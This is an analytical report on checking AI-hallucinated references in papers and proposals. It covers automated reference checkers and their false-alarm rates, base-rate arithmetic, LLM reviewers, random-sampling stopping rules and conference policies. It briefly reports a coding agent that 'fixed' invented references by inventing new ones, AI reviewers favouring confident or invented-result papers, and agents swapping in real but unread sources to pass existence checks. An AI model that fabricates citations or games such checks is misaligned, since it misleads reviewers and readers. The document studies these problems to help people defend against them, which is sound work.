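Rising volume does more damage to the old practice. If submissions grow by a third and the reviewers' total hours stay the same, the time per document falls from six hours to four and a half. Reading takes two of those hours, so the time left for checking falls from four hours to two and a half, even if every author is as careful as before. curl's maintainers are in this position now. They get better reports than they did a year ago but have less time for each.

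They also can't check some claims and trust the rest. A journal reviewer who accepts a wrong minor claim does limited harm, but a maintainer who dismisses a true report leaves a vulnerability in software that runs on billions of devices, and one who believes a false report may create a vulnerability by trying to fix it. Lawyers now have to look up every case in an opponent's brief, whereas they used to be able to assume the cases existed and spend their time arguing about what those cases meant.

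## What automatic checkers catch and what they get wrong

Checking whether a cited paper exists is repetitive and has a fairly clear answer, so it is the obvious part of a review to automate. Several free reference checkers became available in 2026. In tests, the best catch nearly all the bad references, but they also flag so many real ones that a person still has to check the results.

### How a reference checker works

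Stringhini and Blackburn (2026), in *Is This the Real Life?*, describe Hallucinator, a checker they wrote and then used as programme chairs of two computing conferences. The program first extracts the references from a PDF and splits each one into authors, title and identifiers. This is difficult because a PDF doesn't mark where the author list ends and the title begins, and a line break in a long title can leave a hyphen in the text. Stringhini and Blackburn found no existing software that did this reliably, so they wrote rules for 20 reference styles.

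Hallucinator then searches for each reference in databases such as DBLP, Crossref, arXiv and PubMed, and accepts it if the title and authors match. It ignores the year and the journal or conference, since the same conference goes by several names and many papers appear as preprints first. It also checks whether any DOI or arXiv number leads to a different paper. If the databases have no match, the program searches the web and labels anything it finds as weaker evidence.

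A person has to settle the rest. Google Scholar would help with many of these cases but blocks automated searches, so Hallucinator provides a link for the person to click. The two chairs found 19 papers with non-existent references among 706 submissions. One reference was so plausible that its supposed author, another chair, had to look through their publications to be sure they hadn't written it.

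These programs are fast and cheap. Hallucinator checked the 9,777 references in 187 papers in 22 minutes, or about seven seconds per paper. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) report in *Phantom References* that their program, RefChecker, costs about $0.04 per paper. RefChecker can use a language model to read references and needs one to search the web for doubtful ones. According to Russinovich's instructions, it takes one to two seconds per reference with a key to the Semantic Scholar database and five to ten seconds without one, so the sample document's 60 references would take between one and ten minutes. CiteAudit, another checker, is free for up to 500 references a day, according to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*.

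Some checkers give each reference a score. The one that Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Hallucination Detector* finds the closest real paper and compares titles, authors and journals, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

*S* = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

The program labels a reference "verified" if it scores 80 or more, "partial" if it scores from 60 to 79, and "likely hallucinated" if it scores lower. A reference with the exact title of a real paper but the wrong authors and journal scores 60, so the program labels it partial. If the program can't read the authors or the journal, it uses the title score in their place, and the same reference scores 100.

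Neralla and colleagues tried the program on the 100 probable hallucinations that GPTZero had found in NeurIPS papers. It labelled 66 of them likely hallucinated, 28 partial and 6 verified, so it caught 66%, or 94% if "partial" counts as a catch. The researchers credit the author comparison, and the flagged references did have author scores close to zero. But the program tended to label references with false authors and a nearly correct title as partial, because it gives the title more weight than the authors and journal combined. Every reference in the test was false, so the test couldn't measure how often the program flags real ones.

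### Tests that include real references

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, compared five checkers on 104 references they had already checked by hand. Of these, 71 were correct and 33 had something wrong with them.

| Checker | Bad references caught (of 33) | Correct references flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
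| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

The two programs that caught the most bad references also flagged about half of the correct ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed 15 of the 33 bad references. It searches only three databases, which mainly cover computing and related sciences.

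The test was small. All the references came from three documents, and one of those contained 26 of the 33 bad ones. Some of the bad references were real works with a wrong DOI or wrong authors, so the figures don't show how well each program finds works that don't exist.

Stringhini and Blackburn got much better results with Hallucinator on 50 of the NeurIPS papers in which GPTZero had found false references. Hallucinator flagged 172 of 2,649 references, and the two researchers confirmed 107 of those flags (62%) by hand. The other 65 were false alarms, or 2.6% of the real references, compared with 39% in Badalova and Mayr's test. Much of the difference is probably because NeurIPS papers share a template and mostly cite computing research, which the databases cover well. A reviewer of a legal or historical document should expect a false-alarm rate closer to 39%.

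### Why real references fail the check

Of Hallucinator's 65 false alarms, 32 happened because the program misread the PDF, for example by taking the end of the author list as the start of the title. In another 23, the authors in the database differed from those in the reference. This often happens with books, because a database may list a volume's editor where the reference correctly names a chapter's author. It also happens with reports, when one record names a company and the other names its staff. The last ten works, which included datasets and old papers, were real but missing from every source Hallucinator searched. Stringhini and Blackburn add that some publishers in law and the social sciences don't appear in any of the databases.

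Checkers can fail to match works in other languages for several of these reasons at once. A database may list a Russian book under its original title while the reference list gives an English translation, and the author's name can acceptably be spelled several ways in the Latin alphabet. Even a French or Turkish title may not match if the PDF and the database store accented letters differently.

To check web links, Rao and colleagues wrote a program that requests each page. If the server reports that the page doesn't exist, the program looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, because a copy would show that the page once existed. But the program couldn't clearly classify 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls, slow servers and sites that block programs. When the researchers opened 600 of these unclear links in a real browser, 89% led to pages that worked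 or were merely blocked.

Errors by automatic checkers can produce a false scandal. In January 2026 H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. After a reader asked how the figures fitted together, İlter withdrew the result that November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). The program had often joined a DOI to the text that followed it in the PDF, then reported the DOI as invented because it didn't work. It had also mistaken pieces of tables for references and found no references at all in 16 of the papers. Of its 939 flags, 652 were for works that a better program could verify without help, and none was for a fabricated reference.

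For the second audit, İlter took the references from the authors' source files, which avoids most of these errors. The new program verified 93% of 9,281 references, and İlter checked 326 of the others by hand with Claude's help.

| What the 326 references turned out to be | Number |
|---|---|
| Real works | 226 |
| Web pages, reports, theses and similar items | 79 |
| Fabricated references | 13 |
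| Real works with an altered title or name | 4 |
| Unresolved | 4 |

So even a careful program left 25 references to review for every fabricated one. Eight of the 13 fabrications resembled real works so closely that the program called them partial matches, so an editor who looked only at references marked "not found" would have missed them. Two had the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted. İlter also had the program record "not checked" whenever a database failed to respond, so that a busy server wouldn't make a real paper look suspicious.

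### The base-rate problem

When few references are fake, even an accurate checker can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a checker catches 95% of non-existent references and wrongly flags only 1% of real ones, a far lower false-alarm rate than any program achieved in Badalova and Mayr's test. At the rate Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv, 0.39%, a set of 100,000 references contains 390 to works that don't exist. The checker flags about 371 of these and 996 of the 99,610 real references, so only 27% of its 1,367 flags are correct.

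| Non-existent references | Caught | Real references flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, as in the sample document | 95% | 1% | 83% |
| 0.39%, as on arXiv | 95% | 1% | 27% |
| 0.39% | 95% | 2.6%, as for Hallucinator on NeurIPS papers | 13% |
| 0.39% | 97% | 51%, as for RefChecker in the five-way test | 0.7% |

A checker that works well on a document full of bad references can therefore still perform badly on an ordinary one. Even if it wrongly flags only 1% of real references, a paper with 60 real references has a 45% chance of getting at least one flag. A conference that rejected every flagged paper without checking the flags would turn away nearly half of such papers.

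Acting only on papers with several flags can reduce false alarms, and Sakai and colleagues recommend treating a paper as doubtful once it has three or four. But about two-thirds of the papers in which they confirmed a non-existent reference had only one or two flags, so an editor who waited for three would miss them.

The *Lancet* audit of biomedical papers reduced false alarms much further. In *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), three reviewers checked 500 entries blind and confirmed 91% of the flags. The letter reports 4,046 fabricated references (Retraction Watch's figure of 4,406 appears to be a slip). If 9% of those are wrong, the audit mistakenly flagged about 360 of 97.1 million references, or one in 270,000.

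It achieved this by discarding doubtful cases at every step. Pattern rules removed references that the software had misread, and a small language model removed those that looked like careless versions of real titles. The remaining references counted as fabricated only if they were missing from PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The audit covered only the 77% of references that had a PubMed number. A work that doesn't exist has no number of its own, so the audit could find it only if someone had attached another paper's number to it. Topaz and colleagues did not measure how many fabricated references they missed, but they may well have missed most of them.

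This method suits a count of the whole literature, where a false accusation is worse than a missed case. A reviewer with one document can accept a higher share of false flags, because checking a few extra references takes only minutes.

### Checking support with a language model

A language model can read a source and judge whether it supports a sentence, and most of the recent audits of AI research reports rely on this. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that real but inaccurate citations are a bigger problem than invented ones. He also said that researchers are far from being able even to detect the inaccurate ones, which is a little too pessimistic.

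Nobody can be sure how often the model is right. In those audits, the models often disagreed with each other or with human checkers. Two models with similar overall accuracy can also make opposite mistakes, with one passing weak claims and the other failing good ones, so a reviewer needs to know how often a model makes each kind of mistake.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. If each of the 57 real sources in the sample document is 10,000 words long, a model has to read 570,000 words, or about 760,000 tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies charge). At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, this costs a little over $2. The model also needs the full text of each source, which may be behind a paywall.

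A model used as a checker may also share the mistakes of the model that wrote the document. If a writer and a checker each miss one error in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one error in 25 gets past both. If they miss the same errors, the checker catches nothing new. Stringhini and Blackburn saw something like this with references. They asked two coding agents each to write a survey paper, and then to find and fix their own non-existent references. Claude Opus 4.5 reduced its total from three to one. OpenAI's Codex 5.3 began and ended with six, because it fixed one and invented another.

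Both agents are several generations old, and self-checking can work better on a narrower task. It did when Zyskind's systems checked their descriptions of earlier papers one at a time. Checking with a model from a different company is probably still safer, and so is giving it a single claim and the source instead of the whole document.

*Citation integrity in the AI era* (2026) proposes that medical journal editors first confirm that each reference exists and has the right details. Programs could then flag claims that may not match their sources, but an editor would decide whether they do, starting with claims that affect how doctors treat patients.

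### AI reviewers of whole papers

A language model can also review an entire paper, but the largest experiment at a conference tested AI feedback on reviews written by humans, who still judged the papers themselves. The randomized study covered 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025. According to *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the feedback made the reviews clearer, more useful to authors and more responsive.

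A year later, many reviewers seem to have left the whole job to a model. Pangram Labs, which makes AI-detection software, classified 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. Such software makes mistakes, but some cases were hard to dispute. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, a blog post, describes a review that criticised a paper for having too much empty space, probably because the model couldn't see the figures. Another reviewer pasted in the model's answer with its introductory remarks.

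Li and colleagues' AI system simulates three reviewers, a reply from the authors and a final decision. It uses about 200,000 tokens per paper, or 60 cents at the same assumed price. In a controlled test on 50 accepted and 50 rejected ICLR papers, it matched the conference's decision 80% of the time with GPT-5.5, 78% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 66% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Guessing would have given 50%. But human reviewers had given all the rejected papers low scores and the accepted ones high scores, so the test left out the borderline papers that are hardest to judge.

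The researchers then compared 100 human-written papers with 100 AI-written papers on the same topics.

| Reviewing model | Human-written papers accepted | AI-written papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 71% |

AI reviewers accepted more than half of a set of AI-written papers with invented results, and preferred them to real research. To save money, the researchers had the writing model predict the results instead of running the experiments. A human reviewer couldn't have detected this from the text alone either, so the failure is partly a limit of any review that doesn't ask for the data.

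Thirteen annotators with graduate training in computer science compared 15 pairs of papers and preferred the human-written paper in 57% of their judgements and the AI-written one in 33%. But these were the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers had most favoured the AI-written paper, so people would probably have disagreed less with the AI reviewers about ordinary pairs.

Style alone can raise a paper's score. When Li and colleagues had a model polish 40% of the text of human-written papers without changing the results, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just short of the 6 needed for acceptance.

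Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested style more precisely in *Style over Substance?*. They had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 ICLR papers, half of them accepted and half rejected. They told it to keep the content, structure and length the same. Six other models then reviewed both versions.

| Reviewing model | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Only the confident version accepted | Only the cautious version accepted |
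|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| GLM4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| Gemma3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

All six models favoured confident wording. Gemma3 and Qwen3 VL rarely changed a decision, but only because they gave nearly every paper a passing score, including the half that ICLR had rejected.

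The effect comes mainly from lower scores for cautious writing. The original papers had 1.5 hedges ("may", "appears to") per thousand words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions above them. Authors can therefore lose much more by expressing doubt than they gain by sounding bolder. An AI reviewer that marks papers down for caution gives authors a reason to remove qualifications that readers need, although one could defend the lower scores on the ground that "may reduce errors" is a weaker claim than "reduces errors".

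The same experiment found almost no preference between wording typical of native and non-native writers. The models may be fairer here than people, who have long held unpolished English against writers.

Scores also vary by chance. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues had each model review the same paper ten times, the scores had a standard deviation of about half a point for GPT-5.5 and 1.24 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini's variation is much larger than the 0.2-point average difference between the confident and cautious versions, so an author who gets a bad review from it might improve the score more by requesting another review than by rewriting the paper.

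### How much time checkers can save

Looking up the references and registry names takes 210 of the 3,110 minutes budgeted for the sample document. If programs did all of this work perfectly, including the closed-world checks on vocabulary terms, the total would fall by 7%, from just under 52 hours to a little over 48.

False alarms reduce that time saving. At RefChecker's rates in the five-way test, a reviewer would have to recheck about 32 of the 60 references, 29 of which are real. At two minutes each, this would take 64 minutes, about half the time the program had saved.

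Support checks could save much more time, because the errors are more common. At the rates found in medical papers, about ten of the 57 claims that cite a real work would misreport it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags five of the other 47. The reviewer then opens 13 sources instead of 57, which takes about three hours instead of 14. Of the flags, 62% are right, far more than for a reference checker on an ordinary paper. But the model misses two wrong claims, and the reviewer has no reason to check them. Nobody has yet shown that a model can reach these rates on standards proposals.

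The 60 claims without a source would still take 30 hours to check. A model can search for evidence or rerun a calculation, but it can't look up whether the author really took the measurements.

### When authors use the checkers first

Authors can run the same programs before they submit. Rao and colleagues let three models check their own links while answering questions. The share of links that didn't work fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the checker but kept proposing links the program had flagged.

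This means readers will waste less time on dead links. But the researchers measured whether the links worked, not whether the new pages supported the claims. An author or agent replacing a flagged reference can search for a real paper with a similar title and insert it without reading it. The document will then pass every existence check, even if the paper doesn't support the unchanged sentence that cites it.

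If the sample document's author did this with the three non-existent references, the reviewer would have a harder job. A reviewer can quickly find that a work doesn't exist, and that finding is hard to dispute. Finding that a real paper doesn't support a claim takes far longer, and the author can always reply that the reviewer has misread it.

*Against Moral Panic and Citation Fiction*, a critique that proposes stricter checks by journals, argues that a checker freely available to authors teaches careless ones what to change. It calls such a checker an "anti-detection tutor" and recommends that journals show the results only to editors and reviewers. Stringhini and Blackburn disagree. They accept that people may use Hallucinator to hide careless work, but would rather have false references removed before submission, since a real source at least gives the reader something to compare with the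 claim. Their position is more practical, because the programs are already public and journals can't stop authors from using them.

Widespread use of checkers by authors would also make editors' checks less informative. If authors removed nine in ten of the non-existent references on arXiv, the rate would fall from 0.39% to 0.039%. A checker that catches 95% of non-existent references and wrongly flags 1% of real ones would then be right about only one flag in 28. If authors had used the same program as the editors, even fewer of its flags would be right, because most of the remaining non-existent references would be ones it can't detect.

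## How many items to check, and what one false reference shows

A reviewer who checks references by hand has to decide how many to look up. Suppose a list has *N* references, *k* of them false, and the reviewer checks *n* at random. The chance of finding at least one false reference is

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* items from *N*. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain only real references.

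The sample document has 60 references, 3 of them false. The probability that ten random checks miss all three is (50 × 49 × 48) / (60 × 59 × 58), or 0.57, so the reviewer has a 43% chance of finding at least one. The table also shows lists with one and twelve false references.

| False references among 60 | 5 checks | 10 checks | 20 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 17% | 33% | 57 |
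| 3, as in the sample document | 23% | 43% | 71% | 38 |
| 12 | 69% | 91% | over 99% | 12 |

Most affected papers are like the first row. Xu and colleagues found that 89% of the papers with an untraceable or corrupted reference had only one. Sampling is a poor way to find a single false reference, and being nearly certain of finding it takes almost as long as checking everything. At two minutes each, 38 checks take 76 minutes and all 60 take two hours.

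Three reviewers can do much better if they divide the list. With 20 references each, they cover all 60 in 40 minutes. If each of them instead draws 20 at random without consulting the others, and the list contains one false reference, all three will miss it 30% of the time.

A clean sample also proves less than it seems to. If 15 of the 60 references were false, ten random checks would miss all of them only 4% of the time, so ten clean checks are fairly good evidence that fewer than 15 are false. By the usual 5% standard, though, ten clean checks can't rule out 14 false references, and twenty can't rule out six.

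### Random and targeted checks

Reviewers choose what to check by how much it matters. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, interviewed 12 reviewers and surveyed 203 in AI and human-computer interaction. One interviewee said a paper might have a hundred citations but only "three to five papers" were truly important. Another checked references mainly to learn something. In the survey, the odds of reporting more thorough checking were about 3.6 times as high for method citations as for background citations. Only about 3% of those invited gave usable answers, and they may care about citations more than most reviewers do.

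Reviewers get little guidance on how many items to check. Fang and colleagues read the 2026 instructions of six conferences. Only ICLR's encouraged reviewers to look up citations, and they didn't suggest how many.

Targeted checks and random checks serve different purposes. If a proposal cites 60 papers and its case for a new format rests on four of them, a reviewer who opens those four can see whether the case has support, but learns almost nothing about the other 56. A random sample lets the reviewer estimate the accuracy of the whole list, but it may not include any of the four.

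Targeted checks may also miss false references. Authors probably know the papers they build on, and are more likely to ask a model for something to cite in the introduction. If all three false references in the sample document are in background passages, a reviewer who checks the ten most important references will find none of them, while one who checks ten at random has a 43% chance of finding at least one.

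A reviewer can also start with the references that look most suspicious. Suppose that 20 of the 60 references are recent, obscure or missing an identifier, and that these include all three false ones. Checking ten of the 20 at random gives an 89% chance of finding at least one false reference. But the reviewer can't use this sample to estimate how many references in the whole list are false.

Sampling works better for support checks. If ten of the 57 claims with a real source misreport it, five random support checks have a 63% chance of finding at least one. The five checks would take 75 minutes, though, and a misreported source is weak evidence of carelessness because careful authors misreport sources too. To make targeted support checks easier, *Against Moral Panic and Citation Fiction* proposes that authors submit a short note explaining how their sources support a few key assertions.

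### Confirming that a reference is false

Before judging the author, the reviewer has to be sure that the error is the author's. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) examined 828 references, taken from computing-education papers, whose listed authors didn't seem to match the publisher's records. In 229 of them, the printed reference was correct and the publisher's digital copy of it was wrong. Another 188 were acceptable variants of real references.

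Jeremiah (2026) points out in *Broken citation or academic misconduct?* that reference managers and publishers' records can also introduce errors. Jeremiah advises reviewers who can't find a source to tell the editor what they checked. This is better than just reporting the source as fake, because the editor can then repeat the search.

A few cases stay doubtful even after a long search. Xu and colleagues describe a reference to a 2018 article on detecting tampered computer chips. Several papers by one research group cite the article, but the journal named in the reference never published it. It may have been an internal document that outsiders can't see.

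### What one false reference says about the author

One confirmed non-existent reference can raise the chance that the author was careless throughout from 10% to 77%. Suppose that 10% of authors are careless, and that 60% of careless authors' documents contain a non-existent reference, compared with 2% of careful authors' documents. Out of 1,000 documents, careless authors write 100, of which 60 contain a non-existent reference. Careful authors write 900, of which 18 do. Careless authors therefore wrote 60 of the 78 affected documents, or 77%.

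The 60% is plausible for an author who takes references from a model without checking them. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, the model invented 7.1% of 2,736 references on orthopaedics. If an author copied 12 references from it and the errors were independent, there would be a 59% chance that at least one was invented. The errors were not quite independent, since most answers contained none. Newer models with search tools should invent fewer references.

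The 2% is harder to defend. According to *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, people rarely invent references without AI, and no reported cases were known. Before 2025, about 0.9% of each year's computing papers in Xu and colleagues' sample had an untraceable or corrupted reference. But a careful author may have read every source and then asked a model to format the list. If models often introduce errors at that step, a false reference is much weaker evidence.

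| Careful authors' documents with a non-existent reference | Affected documents by careless authors, per 1,000 | Affected documents by careful authors, per 1,000 | Chance that the author is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60 | 18 | 77% |
| 5% | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| 10% | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| 20% | 60 | 180 | 25% |

We can't tell from the published counts which row is right, because they give only the overall rate of false references, and the answer depends on the ratio between the two groups' rates. If 12% of careless documents and 0.4% of careful ones had a non-existent reference, the chance that a document with one was careless would still be 77%. About 1.6% of all documents would then have one, which is close to what Xu and colleagues found for 2025. But the overall rate could also be 1.6% if both groups had the same rate, and then a false reference would not be evidence of carelessness.

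The starting figure of 10% is also a guess. Raising it for newcomers would mean judging by reputation again, and most newcomers' references are real, although Zhao and colleagues found that people who cite non-existent works tend to have published less than comparable authors.

### The dispute over what it proves

When the 53 NeurIPS papers with probable hallucinations became public in January 2026, the conference's board said that "the content of the papers themselves are not necessarily invalidated". *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the full statement. The board suggested that authors might have given a model a partial description of a work and asked it for a formatted reference.

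*Machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes an even more innocent case. A friend of Jessica's, rushing to meet a deadline, gave a model a complete and correct reference list and asked it to fix the formatting. The model added a nonexistent paper and listed the friend as an author, alongside some famous researchers.

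Jessica still rejects the board's position. References are evidence for a paper's claims, so an invented one should be treated as seriously as an invented experimental result. Machine-learning researchers know that models make these errors, so researchers who leave no time to check can't be making accuracy a priority.

Others go further. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, wrote that if a submission contains incontrovertible evidence that its authors didn't check a model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". 404 Media reports that his examples of such evidence included hallucinated references. Tay notes that Dietterich posted this in a thread on X, not on a formal arXiv page. In a statement on papers already accepted, the programme chairs of the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) wrote that a fabricated citation compromises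 "the integrity of the entire document".

Dietterich's other examples are stronger evidence than a false reference. One was a leftover instruction in a table to fill in the real numbers from the experiments. A formatting error wouldn't replace real results with that instruction, and anyone who had read the table would have deleted it.

The two sides partly disagree about how much a reference matters. In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, Spinellis quotes a colleague who compared hallucinated references to typos that don't change a paper's conclusions. Spinellis takes this as a sign that many citations are there only for show. A commenter on Jessica's post points to health papers that cite a study of a disease's burden to explain why the disease is bad. If such a reference is false, the argument survives. But if the false reference is the only source for the claim that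 a format makes messages 30% smaller, the claim has no support, however the error got there.

Reformatting probably doesn't explain most of the NeurIPS cases, since Ansari classed two-thirds of the references as total fabrications, and a model that reformats a real entry is more likely to garble it than to replace every detail. But the case of Jessica's friend shows that a model can also invent an entry while reformatting, and a model working from a vague description might do the same.

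The stricter side is right that a non-existent reference proves that nobody compared the final entry with a real work, but it doesn't prove that nobody ran the experiments. The Decoder points out that the NeurIPS investigation left open whether the affected papers also contain false claims. To settle the dispute, somebody would have to check the claims in papers with and without false references and compare the error rates.

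### What it says about the other references

Zhao and colleagues found that false references are spread thinly across documents, so when a reviewer finds one in a list of 60, the other 59 probably exist.

İlter's audit of 50 survey papers seems to contradict this. Eleven of the 13 fabricated references were in two of the papers. One of those papers also had the most wrong identifiers in the set, and the other had the most titles that only partly matched a real work. İlter concludes that reference problems cluster within papers. But İlter found fabrications in only four papers, and two of those had just one each. Both patterns also appear in Xu and colleagues' much larger sample. Only 11% of the affected papers had more than one bad reference, but those papers contained about 27% of all the bad references. A reviewer who finds one false reference therefore has good reason to look for a second,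 but usually won't find one.

Zhao and colleagues found that real references in papers that also contained invented ones favoured prominent authors more than references in similar unaffected papers did. The invented references show the same bias, which suggests that models chose some of the real ones too. The citing authors may have read those sources, but a reviewer has good reason to check whether a few of them support the claims they are cited for.

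One false reference is weaker evidence about the whole manuscript than the 77% suggests. In manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected, the share of references that don't exist was 4.5 times as high as in those they accepted. The ratio in the worked example was 30, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the 30 compares documents, not references. Rejection is also a crude measure of carelessness, because moderators reject some papers for unrelated reasons, such as being off topic, and accept many careless ones. But these figures come from real manuscripts, and they don't support the view that one false reference is enough to dismiss a paper.

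### A stopping rule

A reviewer with a few hours could use the following rule.

1. Open the sources for the claims on which the recommendation depends, and check that they exist and support the claims. If one doesn't exist, ask the author for a real source.
2. Look up 20 references drawn at random from the whole list. If they all exist, stop, and tell the editor how many were checked.
3. If one doesn't exist, confirm this with a second search, then look up 20 more at random.
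4. If a second non-existent reference turns up at any point, stop and return the document so that the author can check the whole list. Otherwise report the first one and review the document as usual.

If the sample document has ten key references, the first step takes nearly three hours and the second takes 40 minutes. A six-hour review leaves four hours after reading, which is enough for both. The table shows how the random checks would turn out.

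| Non-existent references among 60 | Reviewer finds none | Reviewer finds one | Reviewer finds two and returns the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 3, as in the sample document | 29% | 11% | 60% |
| 12 | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% |

The rule requires a second false reference because a careful author is much less likely to include two by accident than one. If 10% of careful authors' documents contain a non-existent reference, finding one means there is only a 40% chance that the author is careless. If such errors are independent, about 28 in every 1,000 documents contain two or more, 23 by careless authors and 5 by careful ones, so finding a second raises the chance that the author is careless to about 83%.

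Some venues act on the first false reference. According to GPTZero, whose software checks submissions to the language-technology conference EMNLP 2026, the organisers may reject a paper before full review for a single unverifiable reference. A reviewer who returned documents on the first false reference among 20 randomly chosen ones would return the sample document 71% of the time instead of 60%, but would also return a document with a single accidental false reference 33% of the time instead of never.

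A reviewer who follows the rule has a 29% chance of missing all three false references in the sample document, unless one of them is among the key references. That risk may be acceptable for a workshop paper, but for a standard that ten companies will implement, somebody should check the whole list. The errors also may not be independent, because a model can damage several entries at once when it reformats a list. A careful author could then have two false references from one mistake, which is a reason to return the document without accusing anyone.

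The reviewer also has to draw the 20 references with a random number generator, because people who try to choose at random may skip entries that look familiar or tedious. If a program can check all 60 references, the reviewer can skip the sampling and confirm by hand the problems it flags. The reviewer would still wait for a second non-existent reference before returning the document.

The random checks test only whether the cited works exist, so they miss cases where the author has replaced a false reference with a real but irrelevant paper. Only the support checks in the first step could catch these, and they cover ten of the 60 references.

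## Rules that make authors do more of the checking

A reviewer with a few hours can open the sources for about ten claims. The author supposedly read all 60 sources before citing them, and should be able to check the claims much faster. Many editors and conference chairs therefore want authors to do the checking, and to be penalized if they don't.

How much time this saves depends on whether the author has read the sources. If an author who has read a source needs three minutes to find the passage behind a claim, and a reviewer needs 15, then checking the 60 sourced claims in the sample document takes the author three hours and a reviewer 15. But in Xu and colleagues' survey, 41.5% of computing researchers admitted copying reference entries without checking them, and Sakai and colleagues infer from the non-existent references in their own field that authors do not always consult the originals.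 An author who hasn't read the sources is no faster than a reviewer. Even then, it is better for one author to spend 15 hours than for three reviewers to spend 45 hours between them.

Authors also need a reason to check. Suppose that looking up 60 references takes two hours, that the author sees a 20% chance that one of them doesn't exist, and that a rejection would mean 100 hours of extra work. If the venue finds a non-existent reference only 5% of the time, skipping the check adds one hour of work on average, so a selfish author skips it. If the venue finds it 90% of the time, skipping adds 18 hours. A ban equivalent to 1,000 hours of extra work would also make checking worthwhile at the 5% rate, but it would punish a few unlucky authors while most of the others went uncaught.

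This arithmetic helps explain why the rules concentrate on references that don't exist, which a venue can find with software and confirm in minutes. A venue seldom discovers that a real source doesn't support a claim, so authors risk little by not checking. Authors can also avoid most non-existent references without reading anything, by using academic search tools that retrieve real papers. Tay tested 100 references from such tools and found that the tools almost never invent one. They can still cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support.

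### What conferences and arXiv do

While preparing the final versions of papers accepted for its 2026 conference, ACL found more than 100 that cited non-existent works. Software flagged the references, and programme chairs and senior area chairs confirmed that the works did not exist. ACL then rejected the papers, although some authors might already have booked travel. Authors have to resubmit through the normal process.

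That decision also wasted reviewers' work. If each paper received three six-hour reviews, reviewers spent about 1,800 hours on 100 papers, and others will spend about as long again if the authors resubmit. Checking the references before review would have avoided this.

ICLR (2026) checked the references in submissions rather than waiting until papers were accepted. Its software flagged many correct references, such as foreign papers whose titles the authors had translated into English. Area chairs reviewed the flags and the programme chairs checked them all again, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. The programme chairs rejected every paper with a confirmed flag and allowed appeals. In all, ICLR rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions for breaking its rules, but it doesn't say how many of these involved references.

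The NeurIPS main-track handbook (2026) makes authors responsible for every reference and treats hallucinated references as a breach of the code of conduct. It is firmer than the board's January statement but doesn't set a particular penalty for hallucinated references.

NeurIPS also has a track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, and its rule there covered the writing itself, allowing authors to use AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. The track's chairs, in a post by NeurIPS (2026), argue that AI-generated text shifts the work of verification to reviewers, and that the research community should not bear the burden of distinguishing responsible users from the rest. They ran the submissions through Pangram's AI detector and rejected 178 (18.4%) without the usual right of appeal. For another 123, they asked authors for a version history showing that the substance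 of the paper came before the AI's edits and that people had checked the result. The rule puts the burden of proof on authors, but a detector doesn't check whether claims are true, so a model-written paper that its authors had checked line by line could fail and a human-written one with invented references would pass.

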